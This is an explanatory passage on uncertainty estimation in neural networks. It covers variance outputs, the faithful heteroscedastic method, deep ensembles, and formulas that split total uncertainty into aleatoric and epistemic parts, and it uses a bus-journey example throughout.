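### Features that serve only the mean

Repairs that protect the mean can remove information needed to predict the variance. Suppose journeys on Tuesdays and Fridays have the same average length, but Friday journeys vary far more. The day doesn't help predict the mean, so the layers of a network trained only for that task may discard it. A variance output that reads the last of those layers then cannot distinguish Fridays from Tuesdays.

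The "faithful" method completely isolates the mean's training from the variance output. In a network whose mean and variance outputs share layers, it makes two changes to training. It multiplies the mean's gradient by v, which turns (m − y)/v back into m − y, and it blocks the variance output's gradient from reaching the shared layers. The mean output and the shared layers then receive the same updates as in a network without a variance output, so the two networks predict identical means if they start from the same weights and see the data in the same order.

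Both changes are necessary. On a dataset about ships' engines, scaled so that the outcomes have a variance of 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.025 for a network that predicted only the mean and 0.533 for one trained with the ordinary NLL. Rescaling the gradient alone reduced the error to 0.207, since the variance output could still distort the shared layers. Blocking alone gave 0.581, since the mean still neglected high-variance examples. Both changes together brought the error back to 0.025. On all 11 datasets in that comparison, the faithful method had the lowest root-mean-square error or was statistically tied for it.

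By design, the predicted mean also can't be better than the mean-only network's. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* acknowledges this limit and reports a few cases where β-NLL did better than the mean-only network. The method doesn't prevent variance overfitting either. On Boston house prices, it had the most accurate mean but an NLL of 17.4, compared with 0.97 for a constant variance of 1.

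Jordahn and colleagues found evidence on QM9 of the missing features. Even after rescaling, the faithful method had a worse NLL for the internal energy at absolute zero than a single constant variance did. It also predicted lower variances for molecules with larger errors.

Their alternative takes the variance from the whole depth of the network. They train the mean with squared error and then freeze the network. For each layer l, with features z_l, they fit a separate variance on held-out data:

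v_l = softplus(w_l · z_l)

The final prediction is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one for each layer, all with the same mean. Its variance is the average of the v_l. Only the weights w_l need fitting, which takes about an hour on an ordinary processor if the developer has stored the features. The results for the same energy were:

| Method | NLL after rescaling | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
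| Constant variance | −2.85 | 5.64 |
| Ordinary NLL | −2.93 | 5.89 |
| Natural parameters | −2.98 | 5.96 |
| β-NLL | −2.86 | 5.48 |
| Faithful | −2.32 | 5.62 |
| Variances from all layers | −3.46 | 5.64 |

The gap of 0.48 between the best two NLLs means the better method's predicted density at the correct value was typically about 1.6 times the other's. QM9's values come from a deterministic calculation, so nearly all of the variance these methods estimate is the network's error rather than noise.

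Intermediate layers usually gave better variances than the last one. When Jordahn and colleagues replaced the linear variance output on the last layer with a small neural network, the gap closed completely on 10 of 13 tasks and partly on another. On most tasks, then, the last layer still contained the relevant information, but a linear output couldn't extract it. The results suggested that the information had been lost on only two tasks, one of them age estimation. However, the small network failed badly unless its regularisation was well chosen.

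The method is most attractive for models that are too expensive to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two models that predict molecular energies, each trained on 100 million molecules. With 10,000 held-out molecules, it lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. On one QM9 energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough for it to outperform the networks that learned both outputs together.

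Freezing the mean and fitting the variance afterwards also has weaknesses. On California house prices, β-NLL had the better NLL, 0.434 against 0.519. For molecular polarisability, the frozen mean had an error of 0.077, compared with 0.043 for β-NLL, and fitting the variance afterwards can't correct a poor mean. A standard score for detecting unfamiliar molecules is the chance that a random unfamiliar molecule has a higher variance than a random familiar one. The variances fitted afterwards scored higher than those learned with the ordinary NLL on five of the ten QM9 properties and lower on the other five. For the internal energy at absolute zero, they scored 0.71 against 0.91.

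Other results suggest that letting the variance shape the shared layers can help. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) compared shared and separate networks for predicting how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver, training each 60 times. The shared version had a slightly lower average validation NLL (3.37 against 3.46), and its results varied much less between runs. *CAAL* (2026), a method for choosing which atmospheric data to label, aims for a compromise called "controlled decoupling", because the choice of examples depends on a good variance as well as a good mean.

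### How common is the neglect?

Researchers disagree about how often the ordinary NLL harms the mean in practice. Jordahn and colleagues expected it to, but mostly found that it didn't. Training with the ordinary NLL gave a lower average error than training with squared error on 6 of their 13 tasks, a higher one on 5 and the same on 2, and most of the differences were small. They conclude that the older losses work well if developers train until the mean stops improving and then rescale the variances on held-out data.

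They suspect that many reported failures come from stopping training too early. Developers commonly stop when the NLL on held-out data begins to rise. If the variances are collapsing, that can happen while the mean is still improving. The developer then ends up with a half-trained mean and blames the gradients for neglect, though the real cause would be variance overfitting.

Early stopping can't explain the failure on the sine curve, which the network still hadn't fitted after 100 times as many updates as squared error needed. But that experiment combined very low noise with a small network, and Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better. Jordahn and colleagues' own results also show signs of mild neglect. On four closely related molecular energies, ordinary NLL gave an error 4 to 7% higher than squared error did. β-NLL removed the whole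 difference on three of them and about half on the fourth. The mechanism therefore seems to be real, but in large, fully trained networks it raises error by a few percent, far less than the twentyfold increase seen on the ships' engines.

By contrast, Cataldo's electricity forecasts became more accurate when the networks also learned a scale. Two of his three models used β-NLL with β = 0.5, so their results are weak evidence about the unmodified loss. The third used the plain Laplace likelihood, whose gradient for the mean has size 1/b. When the scale b matches the absolute error, this loss favors small errors as much as the Gaussian NLL does. Yet this model improved the most, with average squared error falling by 16.5%, compared with 2.6% and 3.7% for the other two. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

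Cataldo suggests that electricity prices give the scale output something to learn because their volatility changes over time, and that the models in the faithful-regression experiments had no such signal. This explanation doesn't fit one of those experiments, in which the researchers added noise to images of handwritten digits, in a patch whose angle depended on the digit. The noise therefore had a pattern to learn, but the ordinary NLL still gave an error of 2.33, compared with 1.04 for a network that predicted only the mean.

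## How a deep ensemble expresses ignorance

Even a well-trained variance output learns only from errors on recorded journeys. No record covers the bus company's new 2 a.m. service, so the training loss doesn't correct the variance the network predicts for it. A deep ensemble adds a separate signal by training several networks on the same records and measuring how much their predictions differ.

### Training and averaging

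The procedure that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed is short:

1. Choose the number of members, M. Five is the default.
2. Give each member different random starting weights.
3. Train each member with the NLL on the whole dataset, using a different random order of examples.
4. For a new input, average the members' predictive distributions with equal weights.

The members never exchange information, so they can train in parallel. The original recipe also included optional adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. It made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks. An average of five Gaussians can have several peaks, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easier to compute.

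On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Computation grows in proportion to the number of members while the gains shrink, which is why, as Gillis and Trappenberg report, five is a common choice. But five is a small sample for measuring disagreement. If the members' predictions for an input follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured spread. With ten members, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

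### Why each member needs a variance output

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first tried the method on 20 points drawn from y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They compared it with the common shortcut of training five networks on squared error and treating the spread of their predictions as the whole uncertainty. A single network with a variance output gave better error bars than the shortcut. Combining five such networks improved the error bars further, especially far from the training points.

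The shortcut fails because it has no term for noise. Suppose five squared-error networks predict the 8 a.m. journey, and their predictions have a mean of 42 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes. The 95% interval is then 42 ± 1 minutes, but journeys at that hour have a standard deviation of 9 minutes, so only about 9% of them would fall inside it. On a dataset of song release years, the shortcut's 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, those intervals were about five times too narrow.

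The same comparison on other datasets gave these values of the NLL, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Five networks, squared error | Ten networks, squared error | One network, NLL | Five networks, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy use | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Ships' engines | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

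On the first three datasets, most of the gain comes from the variance output, and averaging five networks adds a little more. The ship engine dataset is an exception, probably because it contains almost no noise for a variance output to learn.

Statisticians often build ensembles by bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. With N records and N draws, the chance that a given record appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63% when N is large, so each member misses more than a third of the records. About one sample in twenty would contain none of the bus company's three 4 a.m. journeys. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Bagging suits models whose training always ends at the same solution, because the samples are their only source of variety. Neural networks can reach many solutions, so different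 starting weights provide variety without discarding data.

### Where the data leave the function free

The loss contains terms only for recorded inputs. At 8 a.m., a member that predicted 50 minutes instead of 42 would increase its loss on thousands of records, so training brings every member close to 42. No term covers 2 a.m., so a member's prediction there depends on its starting weights, the path of its training, and how the network extends its curve from neighbouring hours. Five members might predict 41.8, 41.9, 42.0, 42.1 and 42.2 minutes for 8 a.m., a standard deviation of 0.14. For 2 a.m. they might predict 14, 17, 19, 23 and 27 minutes, a standard deviation of 4.6.

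This works only if different starts lead to different functions. Suppose the company fits only a constant to the three 4 a.m. records. The loss then has a single minimum, so every member ends at 20.3 minutes and the disagreement is zero. The true mean is still uncertain, though, with a textbook 95% interval of 20.3 ± 3.8 minutes.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reports experiments on neural networks, mainly using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Networks trained from different starting weights reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular and they often labelled the same image differently. Snapshots from a single training run agreed much more. Changing the order of the training data also made the networks differ, but changing the starting weights had a larger effect.

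Fort and colleagues also built curved paths through weight space that connected one solution to another while keeping the loss low. The predictions changed along these paths, so many different functions fit the training data about equally well. The random initialization helps determine which one an ensemble member learns.

### Comparison with a Bayesian posterior and with dropout

Bayesian statistics provides a standard for how much the ensemble's members should disagree. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights. To get the posterior, they multiply the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability those weights give to the data, then rescale the results to sum to one. The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions from all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The variation among those predictions represents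 epistemic uncertainty, but nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large network.

Many approximations, including the Monte Carlo dropout that Kendall and Gal used, sample networks only from the region around one trained solution. Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled by dropout, or from a Gaussian fitted around the solution, made predictions close to those of the original network, sometimes even when the weights had moved far. They then gave CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories, and measured disagreement with a divergence that is zero when all predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.384 between independently trained networks, 0.155 for samples taken in random directions around one solution, and 0.034 for samples from the simplest Gaussian.

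Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared their ensembles with published dropout results on ten regression datasets. The ensembles had a lower average NLL on eight datasets but a higher root-mean-square error on eight, and many of the differences were within the margins of error. The researchers attribute the larger errors to training with the NLL instead of squared error. Much of the improvement in NLL came from the variance output. On the energy dataset, dropout scored 1.99, a single network with a variance output scored 1.61, and the full ensemble scored 1.38. The evidence that disagreement between members helps is clearer on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers tested digit classifiers on letters, dropout still assigned high confidence to some of them, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose as they added members.

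Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is Bayesian. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting the El Niño climate cycle, points out that each member sits at a peak of the posterior, so even an infinitely large ensemble would not reproduce the whole distribution. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, with a prior learned from the data. But that prior puts all its probability on isolated points, so the argument doesn't establish that the members' spread has the right width.

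*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) made a more direct comparison using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that reaches the true posterior if it runs long enough. Ensembles predicted new data well, but their predictive distributions differed from the sampled ones. Anchored ensembling is one way to bring the two closer. As Gillis and Trappenberg describe, it pulls each member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior. Members would then disagree even in the fitted-constant example.

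### The frequentist reading

A frequentist asks how much a prediction would change if the company recorded a fresh set of journeys and trained again. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) imitate fresh datasets with a form of the bootstrap, repeatedly retraining with random weights on the training examples. They measure disagreement among the retrained models by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. They prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that the data can determine the model's parameters, but Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

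Their estimate is the sum of two parts. The seed part is the average disagreement between networks trained on the same reweighted data with different random seeds. The resampling part is the change in the seed-averaged prediction from one reweighted dataset to another. An ordinary deep ensemble measures only the seed part. To compare the two parts, Jain and Bates trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets, except for ImageNet, where they trained four networks on each of four. The last column below is a rough figure calculated from the other two.

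| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble estimate ÷ seed part | Ensemble estimate ÷ both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On these tasks the ensemble captured between half and four-fifths of the bootstrap estimate, and missed most of the uncertainty that comes from variation between datasets. It ranked inputs in much the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. For the constant fitted to the 4 a.m. records, all the uncertainty about the mean comes from which three journeys the company happened to record, and an ensemble misses all of it.

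Jain and Bates suggest that developers may reduce uncertainty more by training a bigger ensemble than by collecting more data. This seems doubtful for the bus company, because extra members would average out the differences between seeds but add no information about 4 a.m. journeys. More records should reduce both parts.

### Members that are not independent

Training five complete networks takes a lot of computation, so some developers let the members share most of their layers. One such system is a follow-up to the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. In the follow-up, one shared trunk processes the robot's recent states and commands and feeds five small outputs. Singh (2026) calculated in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that 89% of the parameters each member uses are common to all five. If the trunk discards some information, all five outputs lack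 it, so they cannot disagree about it.

Singh trained five separate networks and compared their disagreement with that of the shared-trunk design. For predictions 100 steps (two seconds) ahead, the average error was 5.2 times the predicted standard deviation with separate networks and 10.5 times with a shared trunk. A calibrated Gaussian would give 0.8. Only 15% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation for the separate networks and 8% for the shared trunk, compared with an expected 68%.

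These figures come from only four independent trajectories, but a repeat on 20 found a similar 1.8-fold gain. Sharing may not explain the whole difference. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters and were trained on the data in different orders, and 29% of the improvement came from smaller errors rather than a larger spread.

Most of the remaining overconfidence at 100 steps arose because the software feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them after every step, which keeps their differences from accumulating. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for the separate networks and from 8% to 46% for the shared trunk. Even perfectly independent members might not reach 68%, because noise and errors common to all members add to the total error but not to the disagreement. Disagreement was better at ranking predictions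 by error than at estimating the size of the error. In the published shared-trunk model, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 at 100 steps.

Cross-validation produces members that differ in their training data as well as their seeds. A developer divides the data into five parts, or folds, and trains five networks, each tested on a different fold and trained on the other four. nnU-Net, widely used software for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, does this by default, and researchers often reuse the five networks as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in such outlines. Of the ten that reported using deep ensembles, seven had actually used cross-validation networks.

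Kirscher and colleagues then compared the two designs on three collections of medical images that several experts had outlined. The designs were about equally accurate. The deep ensemble had the lower calibration error on all three collections: 16.7 against 19.3 percentage points, 18.3 against 19.6, and 17.9 against 19.9. It was also slightly better at flagging cases with poor outlines, but the difference was not statistically significant. On two of the collections, the cross-validation networks' uncertainty matched the disagreement between experts slightly better.

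Kirscher and colleagues treat variation from different training data as contaminating epistemic uncertainty. By Jain and Bates's account, it is a legitimate part of epistemic uncertainty that deep ensembles leave out. The calibration results can't show which view is right, because each cross-validation member also trained on 20% less data, which could by itself worsen its calibration.

### Could one larger network do the same?

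Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement provides anything that a larger single network lacks. They compared four averaged image classifiers with one wider network that performed equally well, on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected set of similar photographs. Averaging and the wider network helped on largely the same images, and the correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs.

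An identity connects these improvements to disagreement. If the members predict m₁ to m_M, with average m̄, then for any outcome y

average of (m_k − y)² = (m̄ − y)² + variance of the m_k

Averaging the ensemble members' predictions reduces the squared error by exactly the variance of those predictions. Abe and colleagues derive the same result for classifiers, using the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They conclude that disagreement among the members estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

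*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyzes random-feature regression, a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained. It proves that if each member has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members equals one infinitely wide network. Disagreement among members therefore reflects how far each one is from that wide network, and it shrinks as the members get wider, even with no more training data.

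They also compared ensembles' disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar images. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images, as expected, but so was the members' average uncertainty, the usual estimate of noise. Among images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical for familiar and unfamiliar ones. A measure of ignorance separate from noise should have been higher for the unfamiliar images, and Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference behaves that way. They advise caution in using ensembles to separate noise from ignorance.

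Part of the objection applies only to the ensemble's averaged forecast. A single wider network may match that forecast, but it outputs one distribution and gives no separate estimate of ignorance. Abe and colleagues also accept that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy, and they regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

The result about equal average uncertainty is harder to answer, but it comes from a limited setting. The unfamiliar images were new or artificially corrupted photographs of the same categories as the training images, whereas the 2 a.m. bus runs at an hour with no records. The experiments also covered only classifiers, which must use the same probabilities to express both the answer and the uncertainty about it. A regression network has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, so at 2 a.m. the members' means could diverge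 while their predicted variances stayed small.

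## The formulas that divide total uncertainty

For a single journey, a five-member regression ensemble outputs five means and five variances, and a classification ensemble outputs five sets of probabilities. In both cases, a standard formula uses these outputs to split the total uncertainty of the averaged forecast into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part.

### Variance, for numerical outcomes

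The averaged forecast is equivalent to a draw in two steps: pick one of the members at random, then draw a journey length from that member's predictive distribution. If member k predicts a mean m_k and a variance v_k, the average of y² under its distribution is v_k + m_k². Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean m̄ gives the total variance:

Var(y) = average of (v_k + m_k²) − m̄²

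= average of v_k + (average of m_k² − m̄²)

The first term, the average predicted variance, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The bracketed term, the variance of the predicted means, estimates epistemic uncertainty. This is the law of total variance again, as in the rain-gauge example, with the choice of ensemble member replacing the weather.

Suppose the bus company's ensemble makes the following predictions for the evening rush hour and for 4 a.m., where three records are too few to hold the members together:

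| | Rush hour | 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 40, 41, 39, 40, 40 | 18, 24, 20, 29, 14 |
| Average predicted variance | 64 | 5 |
| Variance of the means | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| Total variance | 64.4 | 31.4 |
| Total standard deviation | 8.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

The 4 a.m. means average 21, and their squared distances from 21 are 9, 9, 1, 64 and 49, which average 26.4. This disagreement makes up 84% of the 4 a.m. forecast's variance, compared with 0.6% at rush hour. The 4 a.m. forecast looks more reliable if judged by total variance alone, because its total is smaller.

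Only variances add up in this way. At 4 a.m. the two standard deviations are 2.2 and 5.1 minutes, and the total standard deviation is 5.6, not their sum of 7.3. Some software divides the sum of squared distances by five, which keeps the identity exact. Other software divides by four, and the resulting variance of 33 is a better estimate of the spread among all the networks that training could have produced, although five members give only a rough estimate either way.

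The formula doesn't count differences in the members' predicted noise as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two members both predict 21 minutes, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 9. The formula gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 5 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0, even though the members predict different distributions.

### Entropy, for categories

Let p_k(y) be the probability that member k gives to category y, and p̄(y) the average over members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(p̄). Because p̄ is the average of the p_k,

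H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y) = average over k of [−Σ p_k(y) log p̄(y)]

Writing log p̄ as log p_k − log(p_k/p̄) splits the bracket in two:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + average of Σ p_k(y) log [p_k(y)/p̄(y)]

The first term is the members' average entropy, the aleatoric estimate. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the averaged prediction, so it can't be negative. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. If exactly one member were right, learning which one would reduce uncertainty about the outcome by this amount, in expectation. Seeing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about which member is right by the same expected amount.

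Houlsby and others proposed this quantity in 2011 for choosing which examples to label, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Depeweg and others with using it to separate noise from ignorance.

Two ensembles can give the same forecast for very different reasons:

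| Members' probability of "late" | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half say 99%, half say 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

A passenger hears "50%" in both cases. In the first, every member predicts 50%. In the second, half the members predict nearly 0% and the other half nearly 100%, so half of them must be badly wrong.

Unlike variance in regression, entropy in classification has a maximum. With two categories it is 0.693 nats, so aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot add up to more than that. If the ensemble members' average entropy is 0.6 nats, mutual information cannot exceed 0.093 nats, however little training data there is.

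### The objections to mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and check the entropy formulas against them. They represent a learner's beliefs as a distribution over the possible probabilities of "late", and an ensemble is a small sample from that distribution.

A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing. A common way to represent knowing nothing is to treat every probability that the bus is late, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.193 nats, and the average entropy is 0.5 nats. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when the learner puts half of their belief on "certainly late" and half on "certainly on time", even though that learner already knows that the bus is perfectly predictable. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information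 measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) defend the result with the example of a machine that lights up either red or green and always shows the same colour. Before anyone presses the button, the hypotheses "always red" and "always green" make opposite predictions. They argue that the difference between predictions should matter, not the number of hypotheses. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) defends mutual information as the expected information gain from new data.

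Both sides are right about the arithmetic. One press of the button reveals everything about the machine, a gain of 0.693 nats. Observing one bus gives the learner with the uniform belief only 0.193 nats on average, and that learner will need many more observations. Mutual information therefore measures how much the learner would gain from the next outcome, which is useful for deciding what to label, but not how much is left to learn.

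A second property is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same if every member's probability moves by the same amount. Mutual information lacks this property too. It is 0.020 nats with members at 40% and 60%, but 0.062 nats with members at 79% and 99%, which are also 20 points apart. Wimmer and colleagues use wider beliefs, uniform from 30% to 70% and from 45% to 85%, and report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect in their example is slight. It is debatable whether mutual information should stay the same under such a shift, because moving from 79% to 99% cuts the chance of an on-time bus from 21% to 1%, a far larger change in the odds than moving from 40% to 60%.

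Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that mutual information always rises when beliefs spread out around an unchanged average. For example, moving members from 40% and 60% to 30% and 70% raises it from 0.020 to 0.082 nats. Wimmer and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, had also objected, mistakenly, that it can fail to rise. Their example goes from two hypotheses at 45% and 95% to the uniform belief, which moves the average from 70% to 50%, and mutual information still rises, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. The mistake has persisted in later work, including *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026).

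The total doesn't change with such a spread, because H(p̄) depends only on the average prediction. The uniform belief and the two-extremes belief therefore have the same total, which Wimmer and colleagues find odd. But if "total" means uncertainty about whether the next bus will be late, the two should be equal, since both learners give a late bus a 50% chance.

### What adding up implies

The objection to additivity is more serious. If the averaged prediction doesn't change, total uncertainty doesn't either, so any rise in the epistemic estimate lowers the aleatoric estimate by the same amount.

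Suppose a bus is late half the time, so the true entropy is 0.693. Two ensemble members have each overfitted to a few records, and one predicts a 90% chance of lateness while the other predicts 10%. Their average is correct, but the formula divides the total uncertainty into 0.325 aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic, so the noise estimate is less than half the true value. As more data bring both members to 50%, the aleatoric estimate will rise to 0.693, even though the noise itself has not changed.

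Wimmer and colleagues argue more generally that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two measures share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then gives zero noise, even for a fair coin. The difference is therefore at best a lower bound on the noise, which rises towards the true value as data accumulate. Mutual information avoids this result only because it doesn't start at its maximum. Under the uniform belief, the noise estimate is 0.5 nats before the learner has seen any buses, although the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.693.

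Wimmer and colleagues suggest giving up exact additivity or letting the two parts have different scales. Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because it depends on the chosen models and inputs.

### Variance for each label

Sale and colleagues return to variance by treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question. An outcome that happens with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so for one label the law of total variance gives

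p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k

Adding up the values for all labels gives an overall figure. In both cases from the entropy table, the total for "late" is 0.25. It splits into 0.25 + 0 when all members predict 50%, and into 0.0099 + 0.2401 when they predict 99% and 1%.

The label-wise split fixes the problem with equal shifts, because the variance is 0.01 both for members predicting 40% and 60% and for members predicting 79% and 99%. It still fails Wimmer and colleagues' standard that the uniform belief should have the maximum, because that belief has a variance of 0.083 and the two-extremes belief has 0.25. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the label-wise split avoids the violations.

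| Property of the epistemic measure | Mutual information | Label-wise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero only when all members agree | Yes | Yes |
| Rises when members spread out around the same average | Yes | Yes |
| Unchanged when all members shift equally | No | Yes |
| Highest when every probability is equally plausible | No | No |

Separate uncertainty figures for each label can also help decide which data to annotate. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble to tell types of cancer apart on whole-body scans. For one patient, the epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, a difference that a single overall number would not have shown. They therefore suggest asking an expert to annotate more examples of lung cancer and lymphoma.

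Raw variance can understate disagreement about rare categories. Toure and Stephens point out that the variance of a probability cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability, so for a category with an average of 1% it is at most 0.0099. Suppose two ensemble members put the chance of a breakdown at 0.1% and 1.9%, and the chance of a late arrival at 49.1% and 50.9%. The variance is 0.000081 for both categories, even though one member's estimate for a breakdown is 19 times the other's and their estimates for a late arrival are nearly equal.

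Their remedy is to divide by the average probability:

C = (variance of p_k) / (2p̄)

For breakdowns C is 0.00405, fifty times the figure for lateness. The formula comes from a second-order approximation to entropy, and the values of C for all labels add up to roughly the mutual information. A drawback is that C again changes when all members shift equally, though Toure and Stephens argue that this sensitivity keeps rare categories visible.

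The approximation works well when the members disagree only slightly. With members at 40% and 60%, the sum is 0.0200 and the mutual information is 0.0201. With members at 1% and 99%, the sum is 0.480 and the mutual information is 0.637. Toure and Stephens use the skewness of the members' probabilities as a warning sign, but in the second case the probabilities are symmetric, so the skewness is zero and gives no warning.

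The variance form also allows a shortcut for models too large to train several times. Grünefeld and colleagues approximate the variance of a probability by the squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights, which takes one forward and one backward pass through a single network. They have to assume that errors in the weights are uncorrelated and equal in size. On small artificial problems, the rank correlation between their estimates and those from a sampling method that needs much more computation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

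### Comparing members in pairs

Mutual information compares each member with the average. Schweighofer and colleagues object that the average may match no plausible model. If half the members say 1% and half say 99%, not one of them believes in 50%. They compare the members with one another instead:

pairwise divergence = average over all pairs j, k of Σ p_j(y) log [p_j(y)/p_k(y)]

Adding and subtracting Σ p̄ log p̄ shows how the two measures are related:

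pairwise divergence = mutual information + average over k of Σ p̄(y) log [p̄(y)/p_k(y)]

The extra term, the reverse mutual information, is never negative, so pairwise divergence is at least as large as mutual information. The aleatoric term is still the average entropy, and the total becomes the average entropy plus the pairwise divergence. With members at 1% and 99%, pairwise divergence is 2.25 nats and mutual information is 0.637. If the members move to 0.1% and 99.9%, pairwise divergence rises to 3.45, but mutual information rises only to 0.685 because it is close to its maximum.

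Pairwise divergence has no upper limit, so aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty no longer have to share a fixed total. But if one member gives zero probability to an outcome and another gives it a positive probability, the divergence is infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues regard this as correct, but in practice one extremely confident member can dominate the result. Pairwise divergence also departs further from the properties Wimmer and colleagues wanted, since it is 0.5 nats for the uniform belief and infinite for the two extremes.

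In regression, pairs have a practical advantage. The entropy of an average of Gaussians has no simple formula, but the divergence between two Gaussians does. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) uses a version for several outputs at once. For a single output it is

½ [(m_j − m_k)²/v_k + v_j/v_k − 1 − log(v_j/v_k)]

If every member predicts the same variance v, the average over all pairs is the variance of the means divided by v. The bus ensemble then scores 0.006 at rush hour and 5.28 at 4 a.m. The two members that agreed on 21 minutes but predicted variances of 1 and 9 score 0.89, so this measure reflects disagreement about the noise. However, the same disagreement about the mean gives a lower score where journey times vary more.

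### Splits from other scoring rules

The choice between averages and pairs becomes clearer in terms of scoring rules, where S(P, Q) is the average penalty for announcing P when outcomes follow Q. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, treat each member in turn as the truth:

- Total: the average of S(p̄, p_k), the penalty for announcing the averaged forecast.
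- Aleatoric: the average of S(p_k, p_k), the penalty that remains for a forecaster who knows the truth.
- Epistemic: the difference, which is what the forecaster would save by learning the truth first.

The logarithmic penalty gives the entropy formulas. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the probabilities, gives label-wise variance summed over labels. In regression, a penalty on the squared error of the predicted mean gives the average of v_k plus the variance of m_k. This penalty ignores the predicted spread, so the variance split misses disagreement about the noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* extends the approach to other penalties for numerical outcomes.

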